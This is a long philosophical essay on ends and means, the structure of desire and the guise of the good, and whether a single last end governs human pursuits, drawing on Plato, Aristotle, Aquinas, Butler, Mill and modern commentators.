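# One End, Many Means: Goal-Directedness, the Structure of Desire, and Whether Aims Can Be Identified from Behaviour

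## What does it mean to pursue one end by different means?

An agent behaves in a goal-directed way when it acts in order to bring something about. People do this most of the time, and many animals seem to do it some of the time. Goals and actions do not match one to one. A person who wants to get fit may run or swim, and a person out running may want fitness, company, or an hour away from the house. Philosophers have argued about this since Plato, mostly because they wanted to know what people desire and whether a whole life can have one purpose. For psychologists and biologists it was a problem of method, because they wanted to infer a creature's goal from its behaviour.

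### Ends and means

An *end*, also called a goal or aim, is what an agent pursues in acting. *Choosing Ends* (Schmidtz 2008), an essay on whether people can choose their goals rationally, defines ends as the things people do pursue, whether or not they ought to, so a burglar's goals count as ends.

An end may be a product or an activity. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle gives a vessel as the end of shipbuilding and victory as the end of strategy, and adds that in other cases the activity is itself the end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) notes that "end" also sometimes refers to an action, such as lighting a room, and sometimes to its result, the room's being lit. If somebody else flicks the switch, a person who wanted the room lit gets what she wanted, but one who wanted to light it herself does not.

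Schmidtz explains the main distinctions with a single example, a person who wakes up wanting to run two miles. Suppose she wants to run just for the sake of being out running. Then the run is a *final end*, something she pursues for its own sake. If she runs because she wants to be healthy, the run is an *instrumental means*: it helps to cause her health and is distinct from it, as saving money helps to buy a house. But she might also run because she wants some aerobic exercise, and running does not cause exercise in the way that it causes health. Running two miles is a way of exercising, which makes the run a *constitutive means*. (Schmidtz himself speaks of instrumental and constitutive ends, because the run is also something the runner aims at.)

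Constitutive means are either ways of realising the end or parts of it. Schmidtz remarks in a footnote that putting on a suit is one way of being well dressed, whereas putting on a tie is part of putting on a suit. A person can carry out an instrumental means perfectly and still miss the end, as when she runs every day for her health but falls ill. If her end is to get exercise, she achieves it by running two miles, because running is a way of exercising. A pianist who plays one measure of a sonata has done part of what she set out to do, but may still stop before the end.

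Most ordinary projects mix the two relations. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason and the Structure of Actions*, buying watercress is an instrumental means to making a salad, while chopping the nuts is part of making it. The same behaviour can stand in either relation, depending on what the agent wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) describes a person whose sleep is disturbed by a drunken reveller and who would rather not give in to the urge to yell at him. His restraint is an instrumental means if he wants nobody to throw rocks at his window, but if he wants to be civil and tolerant, it already counts as civil behaviour, whatever happens next.

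One relation does not exclude another. A father may want his child's welfare for its own sake and also because he sleeps badly when the child is in trouble. Aristotle thought that people would choose honour, pleasure and virtue even if nothing came of them, and that they also choose them for the sake of happiness (the usual translation of *eudaimonia*). Ackrill (1980), in *Aristotle on Eudaimonia*, explains why the two claims are compatible. If happiness consists of activities that are ends in themselves, then a person who pursues one of them for the sake of happiness pursues a part for the sake of the whole, and she can also value the part for its own sake. Aristotle adds that nobody chooses happiness for the sake of anything else, which makes it a candidate for a *last end*, a final end for which a person pursues everything else.

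### Three cases that people run together

The phrase "the same end by different means" covers at least three situations, and an argument that works for one may fail for the others.

The first case is a single agent who changes her means when circumstances change. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Janet wants a yellow mango. She may go to the fridge, go to the shop or ask a friend, depending on where she thinks she can get one. These means are substitutes, so if she finds a mango in the fridge, she has no reason to go to the shop.

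A single agent may also pursue an end through several activities at once. The cook making the salad slices persimmons, chops nuts, adds cress and tosses everything with the dressing. She does not choose among these steps, since the recipe needs all of them. Other activities together contribute to an end without being strictly necessary, as when someone who wants to be healthy runs, sleeps eight hours and gives up smoking. This kind of variety is not evidence of flexibility, because a cook who had learned the recipe by rote, and would be helpless if the shop ran out of cress, would go through the same steps.

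Different people can also share an end but live differently. Aristotle reports that nearly everyone calls the highest good happiness, but that people disagree about what happiness is, some taking it to be pleasure and others wealth or honour. We can easily grant that Janet's end stays the same, since she is one person with one craving, but the claim that different people share an end needs support. Two candidates in an election both want to win, so they want the same thing under that description, but each wants a result that rules out the other's. This makes it harder than it sounds to say whether all people want the same good.

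The evidence differs from case to case as well. To find out whether Janet wants a mango, one can empty the fridge and see whether she sets off for the shop. When someone pursues an end through several activities at once, it is more useful to see which of them stop when the person gives up the end. Schmidtz imagines Kate, who is pursuing a career in surgery. If she does so only for the prestige and one day stops caring about prestige, she loses her reason to be a surgeon, but if she has come to pursue surgery for its own sake, she can carry on. Neither test would settle whether a banker and a monk share an end. That requires an account of what would make their ends the same, which closer observation of the two will not provide.

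### Why the means differ

Suppose that the end really is the same. There are still at least five reasons why the means might differ.

People may have *different views of what the end consists in*. Some ends are too general to act on directly. Schmidtz points out that nobody can simply get exercise; a person has to settle on a specific way of getting it, such as a two-mile run. The vaguer the end, the more room people have to fill it in differently, and happiness is among the vaguest. Aristotle observed that even the same man often identifies happiness with health when he is ill and with wealth when he is poor. Such a man changes his idea of what achieving his end would amount to, whereas Janet changed only her route to what she wanted when she switched from the fridge to the shop. The two changes look alike from the outside.

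*Different beliefs about what causes the end* can likewise lead people with the same end to choose different instrumental means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a person who wants a gin and tonic, mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin, and intends to mix it with tonic. An onlooker who knew what the bottle held, and assumed that she knew too, would have to conclude that she wanted to drink petrol. He would probably notice that something was wrong, because hardly anyone wants to drink petrol, but nothing would alert him if the desire he wrongly attributed to her were an ordinary one.

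*Abilities and costs* vary too. Aristotle says later in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that people who deliberate take the end for granted and, where several means would produce it, ask which does so most easily and best. The answer can differ from person to person. Schmidtz's runner could get her exercise on a stationary bicycle instead, and might compare the two by their effect on her knees and the time they take. Someone with a job waiting in Alaska could fly there or take free passage on a merchant ship, and she should take the ship if the flight costs more than the job pays. A traveller with more money might fly to the same job without considering the fare.

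A person's abilities include being able to rely on themselves to follow through. In an example from Jackson and Pargetter, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an editor asks Professor Procrastinate to review a book. He ought to review it, which requires accepting the commission, but if he accepts, he will very probably never write the review. Professor Dispatch is in the same position, except that he would very probably finish. Even if both care equally about the book being reviewed, it makes sense for Dispatch to accept and for Procrastinate to decline.

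An agent's *other ends* rule some means out. Suppose that a college cannot improve its policy without unanimous approval, and that one old don resists every change. Killing him would be a means to better policy, but a reformer who wants better policy very much will still not do it. An onlooker who considered only the policy might conclude that she was not serious about reform. Some philosophers say that she has no reason at all to kill the don, and others say that she has a reason but that the reasons against it vastly outweigh it. Less extreme conflicts are common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason* mentions a person who subordinates her desire for leisure to professional success because she cannot fully satisfy both. The line between this reason and the previous one is not sharp. If the runner's bicycle would wake the neighbours, one can call the noise a drawback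 of cycling or say that her wish to be a good neighbour rules cycling out.

Finally, the agent may be *indifferent between equally good means*. If her knees, her schedule and the neighbours give her no reason to prefer running to cycling, Schmidtz says, the best she can do is to pick one and get on with it. Joseph Raz holds that whoever has an undefeated reason to do something has reason to follow any one, but only one, of the plans open to her that would help her do it. Two people could therefore have the same ends, beliefs and abilities, and face the same drawbacks, but still act differently, and the difference would carry no information about what they want.

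An agent who rejects one means to an end may still have that end. Someone who intends to go to Alaska but refuses to fly is coherent if she plans to go by sea. She is incoherent only if she intends to go, believes that she will get there only if she intends to fly, and still refuses to form that intention. So an observer can infer little about an agent's ends from a refusal unless he knows that she sees no other means. Even then he may be wrong, because people are sometimes incoherent.

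### Ana and the baker

Ana walks to the bakery every morning. She may want bread, or she may want the baker's company. While the bakery is open, both ends lead her there, and someone who watched her for a year could not tell from the walks alone which she wanted. Then one morning the bakery is closed. Ana goes to the supermarket if she wants bread, or to the baker's home if she wants the baker's company.

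We can learn more about what Ana wants from one day when the bakery is closed than from a year of days when it is open, because on that day the bread and the baker are in different places. Her choice is not conclusive, though, and the inference can go wrong for the same reasons that people pursue one end by different means. Ana may want the baker's company but mistakenly believe that the baker has left town. The baker may live too far away for her to walk. She may think it rude to call uninvited, and go to the supermarket because she has to eat something. If she wants company of any kind, she may knock on a neighbour's door instead. And if two supermarkets are equally near and equally good, her choice between them is no evidence of what she wants.

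The two hypotheses may also leave out other possibilities. Ana could want both the bread and the company, as the father wants his child's welfare for two reasons at once. Or she could want the walk itself, like the runner who runs for the sake of running. In that case she would walk to the closed bakery, turn round and go home content.

Ana's mornings raise two questions. The first is what wanting bread is. If it can lead her to the bakery on Monday, to the supermarket on Tuesday, and to no movement at all while she is asleep, it cannot be a tendency to make some particular movement. The second is whether the observer can tell which end she is pursuing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that if we ascribe preferences to people solely on the basis of what they do, we can interpret virtually anything they choose as an attempt to get the most of what they prefer. A theory that would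 fit Ana's behaviour whatever she did cannot help the observer find out whether she came for the bread.

What a desire is may constrain whether we can identify it from behaviour. Some philosophers, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls interpretationists, hold that having a desire is nothing more than being correctly interpretable as having it, given one's behaviour and situation. On this view, there is no further fact about Ana's end for an ideally placed observer to miss. If the view is wrong, he could watch her in every possible circumstance and still be mistaken about why she goes.

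## Do people who live differently all want the same good?

According to the classical account, everybody wants to be happy, and people live differently because they look for happiness in different things. A banker and a monk could therefore share an end. Plato began this account, Aristotle developed it, and the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas stated it most clearly. Some modern readers find a bolder claim in Plato, that everybody wants what is really good for them, even people who have devoted their lives to something else.

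### What people act for

In Plato's *Gorgias* (translated by W. R. M. Lamb, 1925), Socrates argues with Polus, a pupil of the orator Gorgias. Polus admires orators and tyrants because they can execute, banish or rob anyone they like. Socrates answers that such people do what they think best but not what they want. A patient who takes medicine on his doctor's orders wants to be healthy, not to swallow the medicine and suffer the pain. A merchant who goes to sea wants wealth, not the danger and trouble of the voyage. In general, Socrates says, a person who does something for the sake of something else wants that other thing, not the act itself.

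Socrates then divides everything into good things, bad things and things in between. Wisdom, health and wealth are good. Sitting, walking and sailing are in between, and people do them for the sake of good things. Plato has him say that we walk in pursuit of the good and stand for the sake of the same thing. Likewise, a tyrant executes somebody because he thinks he will be better off. If he will in fact be worse off, he has done what he thought fit but not what he wanted.

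Socrates seems to contradict himself when he first denies that people want the means to their ends and then allows that they do want to execute or banish someone when this is beneficial. Wolfsdorf's study of this argument, *Gorgias 466a4–468e5* (2008), resolves the contradiction by distinguishing two kinds of desire. In Socrates' example, a patient has an *intrinsic desire* for health, which he wants for its own sake, and an *instrumental desire* for medicine, which he wants only because he believes it will help make him healthy. When Socrates says that the patient does not want the medicine, he means that the patient does not want it for its own sake.

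The argument does less to show that people share an end. The patient wants health and the merchant wants wealth, and calling both good does not make them the same end. Wolfsdorf thinks Socrates claims only that people who act for the sake of something generally act for things like wisdom, health and wealth. He finds no mention of an ultimate good that a whole life aims at. His reading fits the examples, although Socrates' remark about walking and standing for the sake of the same thing sounds as if he had something bigger in mind.

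### Lovers who do not get the name

Plato makes the bigger claim in the *Symposium*, also in Lamb's 1925 translation. Socrates reports what the priestess Diotima taught him about love. She asks what a person will have once he gets the good things he loves. Socrates answers that the person will be happy, and she adds that nobody needs to ask why he wants to be happy. They agree that everyone has this wish. But if the wish is love, we need to explain why we say that some people love and others do not.

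Diotima answers that we use the word "love" for only one kind of love. The Greek word for poetry, in its broad sense, covers any activity that brings something into being, so every craftsman is a poet, yet we call only those who work in music and metre poets. In the same way, all desire for good things and for happiness is love, but we don't call people lovers if they pursue these things through money-making, sport or philosophy.

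This would explain why a common desire is easy to overlook, but it does not prove that there is one. A potter and a poet both make things without making the same thing, and the athlete and the money-maker might likewise both desire good things without desiring the same good. Diotima gets more support from her next point, that people will have their own hands and feet cut off if they believe them to be harmful. Even the closest attachments therefore depend on thinking that the thing is good.

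She also says that love is the desire to have the good as one's own for ever. So if the athlete wants happiness for himself and the money-maker wants it for herself, they want the same thing only in the way the two election candidates do.

Some of the lovers Diotima describes fit her thesis badly. Obdrzalek (2010), in *Moral Transformation and the Love of Beauty in Plato's Symposium*, observes that Plato never shows these lovers pursuing the good, or tells us what good they seek. Alcestis and Achilles die for undying fame, and people envy Homer and Hesiod because their poems have brought them glory. On Diotima's account, such people want immortality so that they can possess the good for ever, but Obdrzalek argues that they seem to love immortality itself. Diotima could answer that they take fame to be their good, but she could say this about any pursuit.

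### More than a shared word

Aristotle says that people agree in words that happiness is the highest good. A merely verbal agreement would matter little, since people can use the same word for different ends. But his own arguments about particular ways of life suggest that they agree on more than the word.

Aristotle says that refined people who lead a political life identify happiness with honour. He objects that honour depends on those who give it, whereas we expect the good to be a person's own and hard to take away. People also want honour from those who know them and have practical wisdom, as if to assure themselves that they are good, which suggests that they value virtue more than honour. But virtue does not seem to be enough either, because a virtuous person could sleep through life or suffer terrible misfortunes. He also rejects wealth, because it is only useful for getting other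 things.

A person who used "happiness" simply as another word for honour could ignore the complaint that honour is insecure. He has to answer it only if he wants something that meets further conditions and believes that honour meets them. Two of Aristotle's conditions are that nobody chooses happiness for the sake of anything else, and that happiness by itself makes life desirable and lacking in nothing. So if his arguments have any force against the people he is criticising, they share with him a set of demands on whatever is to count as happiness, not just the word, and they disagree about what meets those demands. Aristotle concedes that to call happiness the chief good "seems a platitude", and goes on to look for a fuller account.

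### Aquinas on the sweetness of wine and honey

Aquinas addresses the problem of variety in an article of his *Summa Theologiae*, *Whether all men have the same last end*. As usual, he begins with objections to the view he will defend. The second is that men cannot all have the same last end, because a man's last end rules his entire life and men obviously have different pursuits.

Aquinas replies that we can speak of the last end in two ways. We can mean the *aspect* of last end, which is what it is for something to be a last end. Everyone agrees in desiring this, because everyone desires the fulfilment of their perfection, and a last end consists in this fulfilment. We can also mean the *thing* in which a person expects to find that fulfilment. People differ about this, and so have different pursuits. Some desire riches as their complete good, others pleasure, and others something else.

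So the objector is right that a last end rules a life, but he overlooks that a person must first settle on what would fulfil him, just as Schmidtz's runner had to settle on a way of getting exercise. A desire for fulfilment does not by itself determine whether someone opens a bank account or enters a monastery. For the man who seeks his complete good in riches, being rich is a constitutive means to fulfilment, not an instrumental one, so he and the monk could agree about every question of cause and effect and still live differently.

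In *Man's Ultimate End*, the question to which the article belongs, Aquinas says that the will has the good in general as its object, whereas the appetite of an animal without reason is fixed on some particular good. On this view, people can pursue what they want in so many ways because what they want is general.

Aquinas illustrates the distinction by comparing the last end to sweetness. Everybody finds the sweet pleasant, but some like the sweetness of wine best and others the sweetness of honey. He still holds that some choices are better than others. The best sweetness, he says, is the one that most pleases the person with the best taste, and the most complete good is the one that a person with well-disposed affections desires as his last end. People can therefore be mistaken about where their good lies. Sinners turn away from the thing in which their last end really consists, but they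 still intend a last end and look for it in other things.

The comparison assumes that people want things because they see them as fulfilling. But a man who likes wine, which is sweet, may like it for the alcohol or the company rather than the sweetness. Likewise, a man may see riches as fulfilling but want them for some other reason. Unless the banker and the monk both want what they do because they see it as fulfilling, Aquinas has shown only that one description fits both their ends, not that they share an end.

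### Wanting what is really good

Barney's *Plato on the Desire for the Good* distinguishes two ways of understanding the claim that everyone desires the good. The Appearance thesis is that people desire what they take to be good, and the Reality thesis is that they can desire only what is in fact good. The two seem to conflict over Archelaus, a brutal tyrant whom Polus admires. Suppose that power without wisdom is not really good, and that Archelaus says he wants to be the most powerful man in Macedonia. According to the Appearance thesis, he does want power, because he thinks it good, but according to the Reality thesis he does not, whatever he says.

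Terry Penner and Christopher Rowe defend the second view as the one Plato's Socrates held. Penner's argument, which Wolfsdorf quotes, starts from parents who want what is best for their children. These parents want what really is best, even if it differs from what they think is best, and only an obtuse parent would suppose that the two are very likely to coincide. Penner asks why it should be any different when people want something for themselves.

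Rowe, in *The Symposium as a Socratic Dialogue*, gives the resulting theory of action, in which people always act from a desire for their own real good and do the wrong thing because they are mistaken about what that good is. The banker and the monk then both desire their own real good and differ only in what they believe will secure it. At least one of them may be quite wrong about what he wants.

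Wolfsdorf uses an example to show how much this view changes. Suppose that marrying an heiress really would make John happy, that he wants to marry one, and that he wrongly believes Mary is an heiress. If people desire what seems good to them, John wants to marry Mary. On Penner's view he does not, even though he may be about to marry her, because marrying Mary will not bring him the happiness he wants. Penner counts the consequences of an action as part of what the action is, so the marriage John wants and the one he is about to enter are different actions.

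This is partly right. In an example Barney takes from Gerasimos Santas, a person who wants pepper reaches for the salt. She is about to get something she does not want, and a friend might well tell her so. The woman who mistook petrol for gin was in the same position. But both would stop as soon as they learned of their mistake, and it is much less clear that Archelaus would. As Barney says, his mistake may involve a whole network of false beliefs about value, and he is likely to resist correction.

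The example of the parents also supports less than Penner claims. A mother who wants what is best for her son, and believes that a legal career would be best, ordinarily also wants him to become a lawyer. If the career would in fact make him miserable, her two desires cannot both be satisfied, but she could still have both. And we need her desire that he become a lawyer to explain why she is paying for law school, unless we follow Rowe and explain it by her belief about law school.

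Barney reconciles the two theses by weakening the Reality thesis. Someone who wants an apple wants a real apple, but the word "real" adds nothing to the description of what they want. Likewise, people desire what seems good to them, but not *as* something that merely seems good. They are trying to get what is good, and they can fail. On this reading, Archelaus does want power, because he mistakenly thinks it is good. Others keep stronger versions of both theses. Agnes Callard, in *Everyone Desires the Good* (2017), argues that for Socrates a person desires a thing only if it both is good and appears good to them, so people desire only some of the things they think they desire. Chafets also attributes both theses to Socrates, but takes the Appearance thesis to concern what people must believe whenever they act.

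Barney's reading seems the most useful for explaining conduct. It allows that people can be wrong about the good without denying that they want the things they spend their lives pursuing. It also weakens the claim that they all want the same good, since on this reading everyone tries to get what is good, but the particular things they want differ as much as they appear to.

### Can so general an end explain anything?

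If people both walk and stand still for the sake of the good, the good cannot explain why a man is walking rather than standing still. Nor can a wish for happiness explain why someone became a banker rather than a monk. The difficulty is greatest for Penner and Rowe, who hold that the desire behind action is the same in everyone and that all differences in conduct come from belief. An observer who agreed with them would already know everyone's end, and could learn only what people believe by watching them.

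A defender can reply that the general desire explains why people abandon a pursuit that disappoints them. Suppose a woman spends twenty years getting rich, succeeds, and finds her life no better. If wealth was all she wanted, she should be content. Her discontent and her decision to try something else make sense if she wanted wealth because she expected to find happiness in it. Rachana Kamtekar, whose interpretation of Plato Barney describes, relies on evidence of this kind. On her account, whether people are satisfied when they get what they were after is better evidence of what they want than the desires they profess.

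The reply has some force, because it uses the general end to explain something that a desire for wealth could not. But the woman's disappointment shows only that she wanted something besides wealth, which need not have been happiness. She may have wanted to feel secure, or to impress her father, and found that money did neither. Either explanation would account for her discontent and give us a better idea of what she is likely to do next. Alternatively, her desires may have changed in twenty years.

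If disappointment is evidence that a person wanted more than she got, contentment should be evidence that she got what she wanted. Yet Penner and Rowe would say that a contented tyrant has still not got what he wants. They could add that he would be discontented if he understood his situation. Perhaps he would, but nobody could learn this by watching him enjoy his power.

### Wanting what one does not think good

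Most of these accounts rely on a thesis that philosophers call the *guise of the good*, which holds that people see whatever they desire as good in some way. "Good" here does not mean morally good, so a thief can satisfy the thesis by thinking that the money will do him good.

Barney reconstructs an argument from Plato's *Meno* that nobody desires what they expect to make them unhappy. People who desire bad things either think these things are good or know they are bad. Those who say they know, but expect to benefit, do not really know, so they belong in the first group. That leaves people who desire things they expect to harm them and so make them unhappy. Socrates says there are no such people, because nobody wants to be unhappy.

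The last step is open to doubt. A smoker may know that cigarettes will make her unhappy, not want to be unhappy, and still want a cigarette. Barney answers that Plato requires only that a person see something valuable in what she wants, such as pleasure or freedom, not that she think it serves her long-term welfare. The smoker meets this condition because she expects to enjoy her cigarette.

Bodily appetites look like a harder case. Anthony Price, whom Rowe quotes, finds it easier to suppose that they have ends of their own, perhaps only the pleasure of the moment. Rowe grants that hunger need not have happiness as its object, but he holds that when a hungry man eats, he is moved by a desire for his good, which in that situation includes eating. This protects the theory, but it is not clear what would distinguish such a man from one whom hunger moved directly. Both would eat, and both might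 stop if they learned that the food was poisoned.

Plato may supply a counterexample. Diotima first asked Socrates what a lover of *beautiful* things will have when he gets them, and he could not answer until she replaced the beautiful with the good. Fine (2019), in *The Guise of the Beautiful*, concludes that what people love as beautiful need not appear good to them. Beauty attracts them at once, but they judge whether something is good by asking what benefit it brings, as they might with an unpleasant medical procedure. Lovers can therefore pursue beauty without knowing why and without thinking that it will make them happy. Someone could defend the guise of the good by counting beauty as one way of being good, but then "good" would no longer mean "beneficial", which is what it meant in the argument of the *Meno*.

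Two modern critics reject the thesis outright. Michael Stocker, in *Desiring the Bad* (1979), argues that what people value can differ from what moves them. A person in despair may see how much good she could do and have no wish to do it, and a person may want to harm someone precisely because it would be harmful. Only the second case contradicts the guise of the good, since that thesis does not say that people desire everything they think good. David Velleman, in *The Guise of the Good* (1992), argues that to desire something is to regard it as something to be brought about, which is different from regarding it as good. Desire aims at what is attainable, in his view, so a person in a destructive mood can want a thing because it is bad.

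Sergio Tenenbaum replies, in *Appearances of the Good* (2007), that to desire something is for it to appear good, which does not require judging it good. A straight stick in water still looks bent to someone who knows it is straight. Likewise, revenge can still look good to a man who has concluded that it would be bad. Joseph Raz defends the thesis chiefly as a claim about intentional action. People who act for a reason believe there is some good in what they are doing, though they need not think it the best option, and mere urges may fall outside the thesis. Aquinas had already drawn a similar limit in *Man's Ultimate End*, where he says that a man who strokes his beard while thinking hard about something else is not performing a properly human act, because the movement does not come from deliberation.

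These replies work well for ordinary spite, in which the other person's suffering usually looks like getting even to the spiteful person. They work less well for a man who smashes his own crockery because doing so is stupid and wasteful. Tenenbaum could say that the waste looks good to the man, perhaps as defiance or relief, but he needs evidence for this beyond the man's wanting it, or he is only saving the theory. Sometimes there is such evidence. If the man wants relief, for example, he should lose interest once he finds that smashing plates does not relieve him. If he carries on and can say nothing in favour of it, Velleman's description is more natural.

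But even if the guise of the good is true, it does not show that people all want the same good. A man can want revenge as satisfying, a promotion as honourable and a drink as pleasant, and "good" may stand for a different merit each time. Aristotle argues against Plato that honour, wisdom and pleasure are all good in themselves, but that what makes each one good is different, so the good is not a single element they share. If he is right, the banker and the monk do not have the same end merely because each sees some good in what he does. They share an end in Aquinas's sense only if each also wants his life as a whole to be complete and does everything else for the sake of that.

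## How are one person's many pursuits related to a single end?

Even if the banker and the monk do not share an end, each might have one that governs his whole life. But a single person's pursuits can look as unrelated as theirs. Ruth, for example, keeps the accounts of a furniture shop, paints on her free mornings, and has dinner every Friday with friends from school. According to Aquinas, she does all of this for the sake of one last end, and many readers think Aristotle would have agreed. Others think she may simply have several ends.

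### The argument for one last end

Aristotle begins the *Nicomachean Ethics* by ordering pursuits according to what they serve. Bridle-making serves riding, and in war riding serves strategy, whose end is victory. He then argues that if there is an end we desire for its own sake, and we desire everything else for the sake of it, that end must be the chief good. He also supposes that we do not choose everything for the sake of something else, because then the process would go on to infinity and our desire would be "empty and vain".

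Aquinas develops the point about infinity in *Man's Ultimate End* by distinguishing the order in which a person intends things from the order in which she does them. Suppose Ruth wants to spend a fortnight painting by the sea. She intends the fortnight first but gets to it last, because she first has to take on extra accounts, save the money and book a room. Aquinas thinks both orders need a starting point. Without something she wanted first, nothing would move her to want the rest, and without a first step she would never stop deliberating and begin.

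This is persuasive about purely instrumental desires. Ruth wants the extra accounts only for the money, and the money only for the fortnight. If she wanted the fortnight only for something further, and that only for something else, and so on without end, nothing in the series would attract her.

But Vranas (2005), in *Aristotle on the Best Good*, points out that a series of desires can avoid being infinite without coming to a stop, because it can go round in a circle. Ruth might paint to relax, relax to work well, and work to paint. Sarah Broadie and Christopher Rowe reply that she could then get everything she desired and still get nothing she really wanted, since she would want none of it for its own sake. Vranas answers that she might also want something in the circle for its own sake. If Ruth loves painting, her desires are not empty, even though she also paints to relax. Green (2015),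 in *Aristotle's Illicit Quantifier Shift*, objects that Aristotle meant to rule circles out. He may have, but his argument against an infinite series does not exclude them. The argument supports the claim that Ruth must want something for its own sake, but not that she must want something *only* for its own sake.

### Every chain stops somewhere

There is a bigger difficulty even if we ignore circles. Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, criticises the Aristotelian proof of a final end, and Peter Geach makes a similar charge in *History of a Fallacy* (1958). That every chain of reasons stops somewhere does not imply that there is somewhere that every chain stops. As Green illustrates the mistake, all fathers have a child, but there is no child that all fathers have. If *Pxy* means that someone pursues *x* for the sake of *y*, the fallacy is to move from

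∀x ∃y Pxy (for everything she pursues, there is some end for the sake of which she pursues it)

to

∃y ∀x Pxy (there is some end for the sake of which she pursues everything).

Ruth keeps accounts to pay the rent and buy paint. She says that she paints because she loves the colours, and that she goes to dinner on Fridays because the people are good company. Her explanations end there. Anscombe holds that once a person has said what is desirable about a thing, it no longer makes sense to ask what she wants it for, and also that good takes many forms. So Ruth's chains of reasons may all end, but in different goods.

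Anscombe keeps part of the Aristotelian picture, since she thinks there could be no intentional action without some chains of reasons. Candace Vogler, who takes herself to be following Anscombe, gives the large-scale end even less importance. She says people can just tie their shoes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she holds that a theory requiring such acts to draw on a large-scale conception of the good models rationality on something like paranoia.

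Scholars disagree about whether Aristotle committed the fallacy. Ackrill thinks he did, because the remark about infinity would otherwise have no purpose in the sentence. Vranas, developing a proposal by Michael Wedin, answers that Aristotle needs both of his conditions. Suppose Ruth pursues everything for the sake of happiness. Then she pursues everything except happiness for the sake of something else. So if there is anything she does not pursue for the sake of something else, it must be happiness. In that case she cannot have a second end for which she pursues everything, because she would then pursue happiness for the sake of that end. The two conditions together therefore guarantee that the chief good is unique. Green also thinks Aristotle did not commit the fallacy, arguing that he states only what would follow if both conditions held.

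These defences rescue Aristotle's logic, but both treat it only as a condition that Ruth pursues everything for the sake of one end, and neither gives us a reason to think she does. Vranas finds the start of an argument for it in the ordering of crafts. If every chain of pursuits led up to one highest pursuit with one end, that end would be the end of every pursuit. Aristotle proposes politics as the highest pursuit because it directs the others. But a city might regulate when and where Ruth paints without becoming what she paints for. A few chapters later Aristotle is cautious, and says that if there are several ends of what we do, the good we can achieve by action will be all of them.

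### What Aquinas adds

Aquinas's argument against an infinite series seems to show only that each human act has a last end, as Alfred Freddoso remarks in his notes on the *Treatise on Beatitude*. Aquinas sees that he must still prove that each person has only one last end, and he argues for this in the next article, the fifth.

Aquinas's best argument is that a person desires her last end as her complete good, which would leave her nothing further to desire. If Ruth desired painting as her last end, she could not also desire friendship as a last end, because painting alone would then leave her something to desire. Aquinas also argues that rational desire must begin from what we desire naturally, and that nature tends to only one thing. Finally, he argues that all possible objects of the will belong to one genus, the desirable, and that a genus has one first principle. The last two arguments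 will not convince Anscombe or Geach. Ruth's pursuits can all be desirable without her desiring them all for the sake of one thing.

The argument from completeness shows only that Ruth has at most one complete good, and she may have none. She could want to paint and to see her friends without wanting anything that would leave her nothing more to desire.

Aquinas tries to close this gap in the sixth article. He argues that if a person desires something, but not as her complete good, she must desire it as tending towards that good, because a beginning is always for the sake of its completion. Ruth does make her first brushstrokes for the sake of the finished picture, but it is harder to see how the finished picture is itself the beginning of something further.

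Aquinas considers some obvious counterexamples. People play games with no further purpose, and they study for the sake of knowing. He replies that a game does the player good by being pleasant or restful, and that knowledge is part of the complete good of the person who seeks it. Ruth doesn't have to keep her last end in mind, just as a traveller doesn't have to think about his destination at every step.

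These replies work better if the last end can have parts, and Aquinas allows that it can. Augustine reported that some philosophers proposed four things as man's last end, including pleasure, tranquillity and virtue. Aquinas says that they meant a single good composed of all four. Freddoso therefore calls the claim of the fifth article purely formal. A person's last end is her own fulfilment, and under that description it is one, even if in practice she strives for many goods.

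So Aquinas can answer the fallacy charge, but his answer changes what his conclusion means. Ruth's chains can stop in different places and still stop in one good if those places are parts of it. But he has not shown that she wants them *as* parts of that good, since she might just want each of them separately.

### Desires with their own objects

Joseph Butler thought that people want particular things, and not only as a means to happiness. In the eleventh of his *Fifteen Sermons* (1726), he distinguishes *self-love*, a general desire for one's own happiness, from particular passions and appetites, such as hunger, which are desires for external things. A hungry man wants food, not the pleasure of eating it. Butler argues that the pleasure depends on the appetite. We enjoy eating food more than swallowing a stone because we have an appetite for food and none for stones.

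Self-love therefore presupposes other desires, since somebody who wanted only to be happy would have nothing to be happy about. On this view, Ruth paints because she wants to paint and sees her friends because she is fond of them. Her separate desire for happiness may lead her to stop painting at midnight because she would otherwise be miserable at work the next day, or to keep a job that she dislikes. Butler can thus agree that everyone wants to be happy while denying that anyone does everything for the sake of happiness.

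In *Hedonism and Butler's Stone* (1992), Elliott Sober questions Butler's argument. Even if nobody would enjoy eating without first wanting food, this shows only that the desire for food comes before the pleasure of eating. The desire for food could still come from an earlier desire for pleasure, since a man might want food *because* he expects to enjoy it.

We can also doubt that all pleasure needs a prior desire. A person who smells baking bread on her way to work may enjoy it without having wanted anything like it. Ruth's pleasure in painting must depend on something about her, since other people find painting tedious, but this could be a liking for colour rather than a desire to paint. Still, Butler's positive account seems right about many of our desires. If Ruth's friend is ill and she wants him to recover, we need not suppose that she wants the pleasure his recovery would give her.

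### Ends that have other ends as parts

John Stuart Mill holds, unlike Butler, that people desire nothing but happiness, so he has to explain how some of them can desire virtue or money for its own sake. In the fourth chapter of *Utilitarianism* (1861), he answers that something a person first desired as a means to happiness can become *part* of the happiness she desires. Money is originally no more desirable than a heap of shiny pebbles. People want it for what it will buy, but they come to associate it so closely with the things they can buy that some of them want to have it more than they want to spend it. Mill says the same about power, fame and virtue, although he thinks that we should encourage the love of virtue and that the love of money can make a person a nuisance to others.

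Ruth may have started keeping accounts to pay her rent. If she now checks her savings every evening, has no plans to spend them, and would be miserable if they shrank, Mill would say that having money has become part of her happiness.

G. E. Moore found this absurd. In *Principia Ethica* (1903), he points out that Mill defines happiness as pleasure and the absence of pain, and asks how actual coins could be part of a pleasant feeling. Mill could reply that Ruth's enjoyment of having money, rather than the coins, is part of her happiness. But then she seems to want the money for the sake of the enjoyment, which makes the money a means again. If he says instead that having the money is part of her happiness, then happiness cannot consist only of pleasure.

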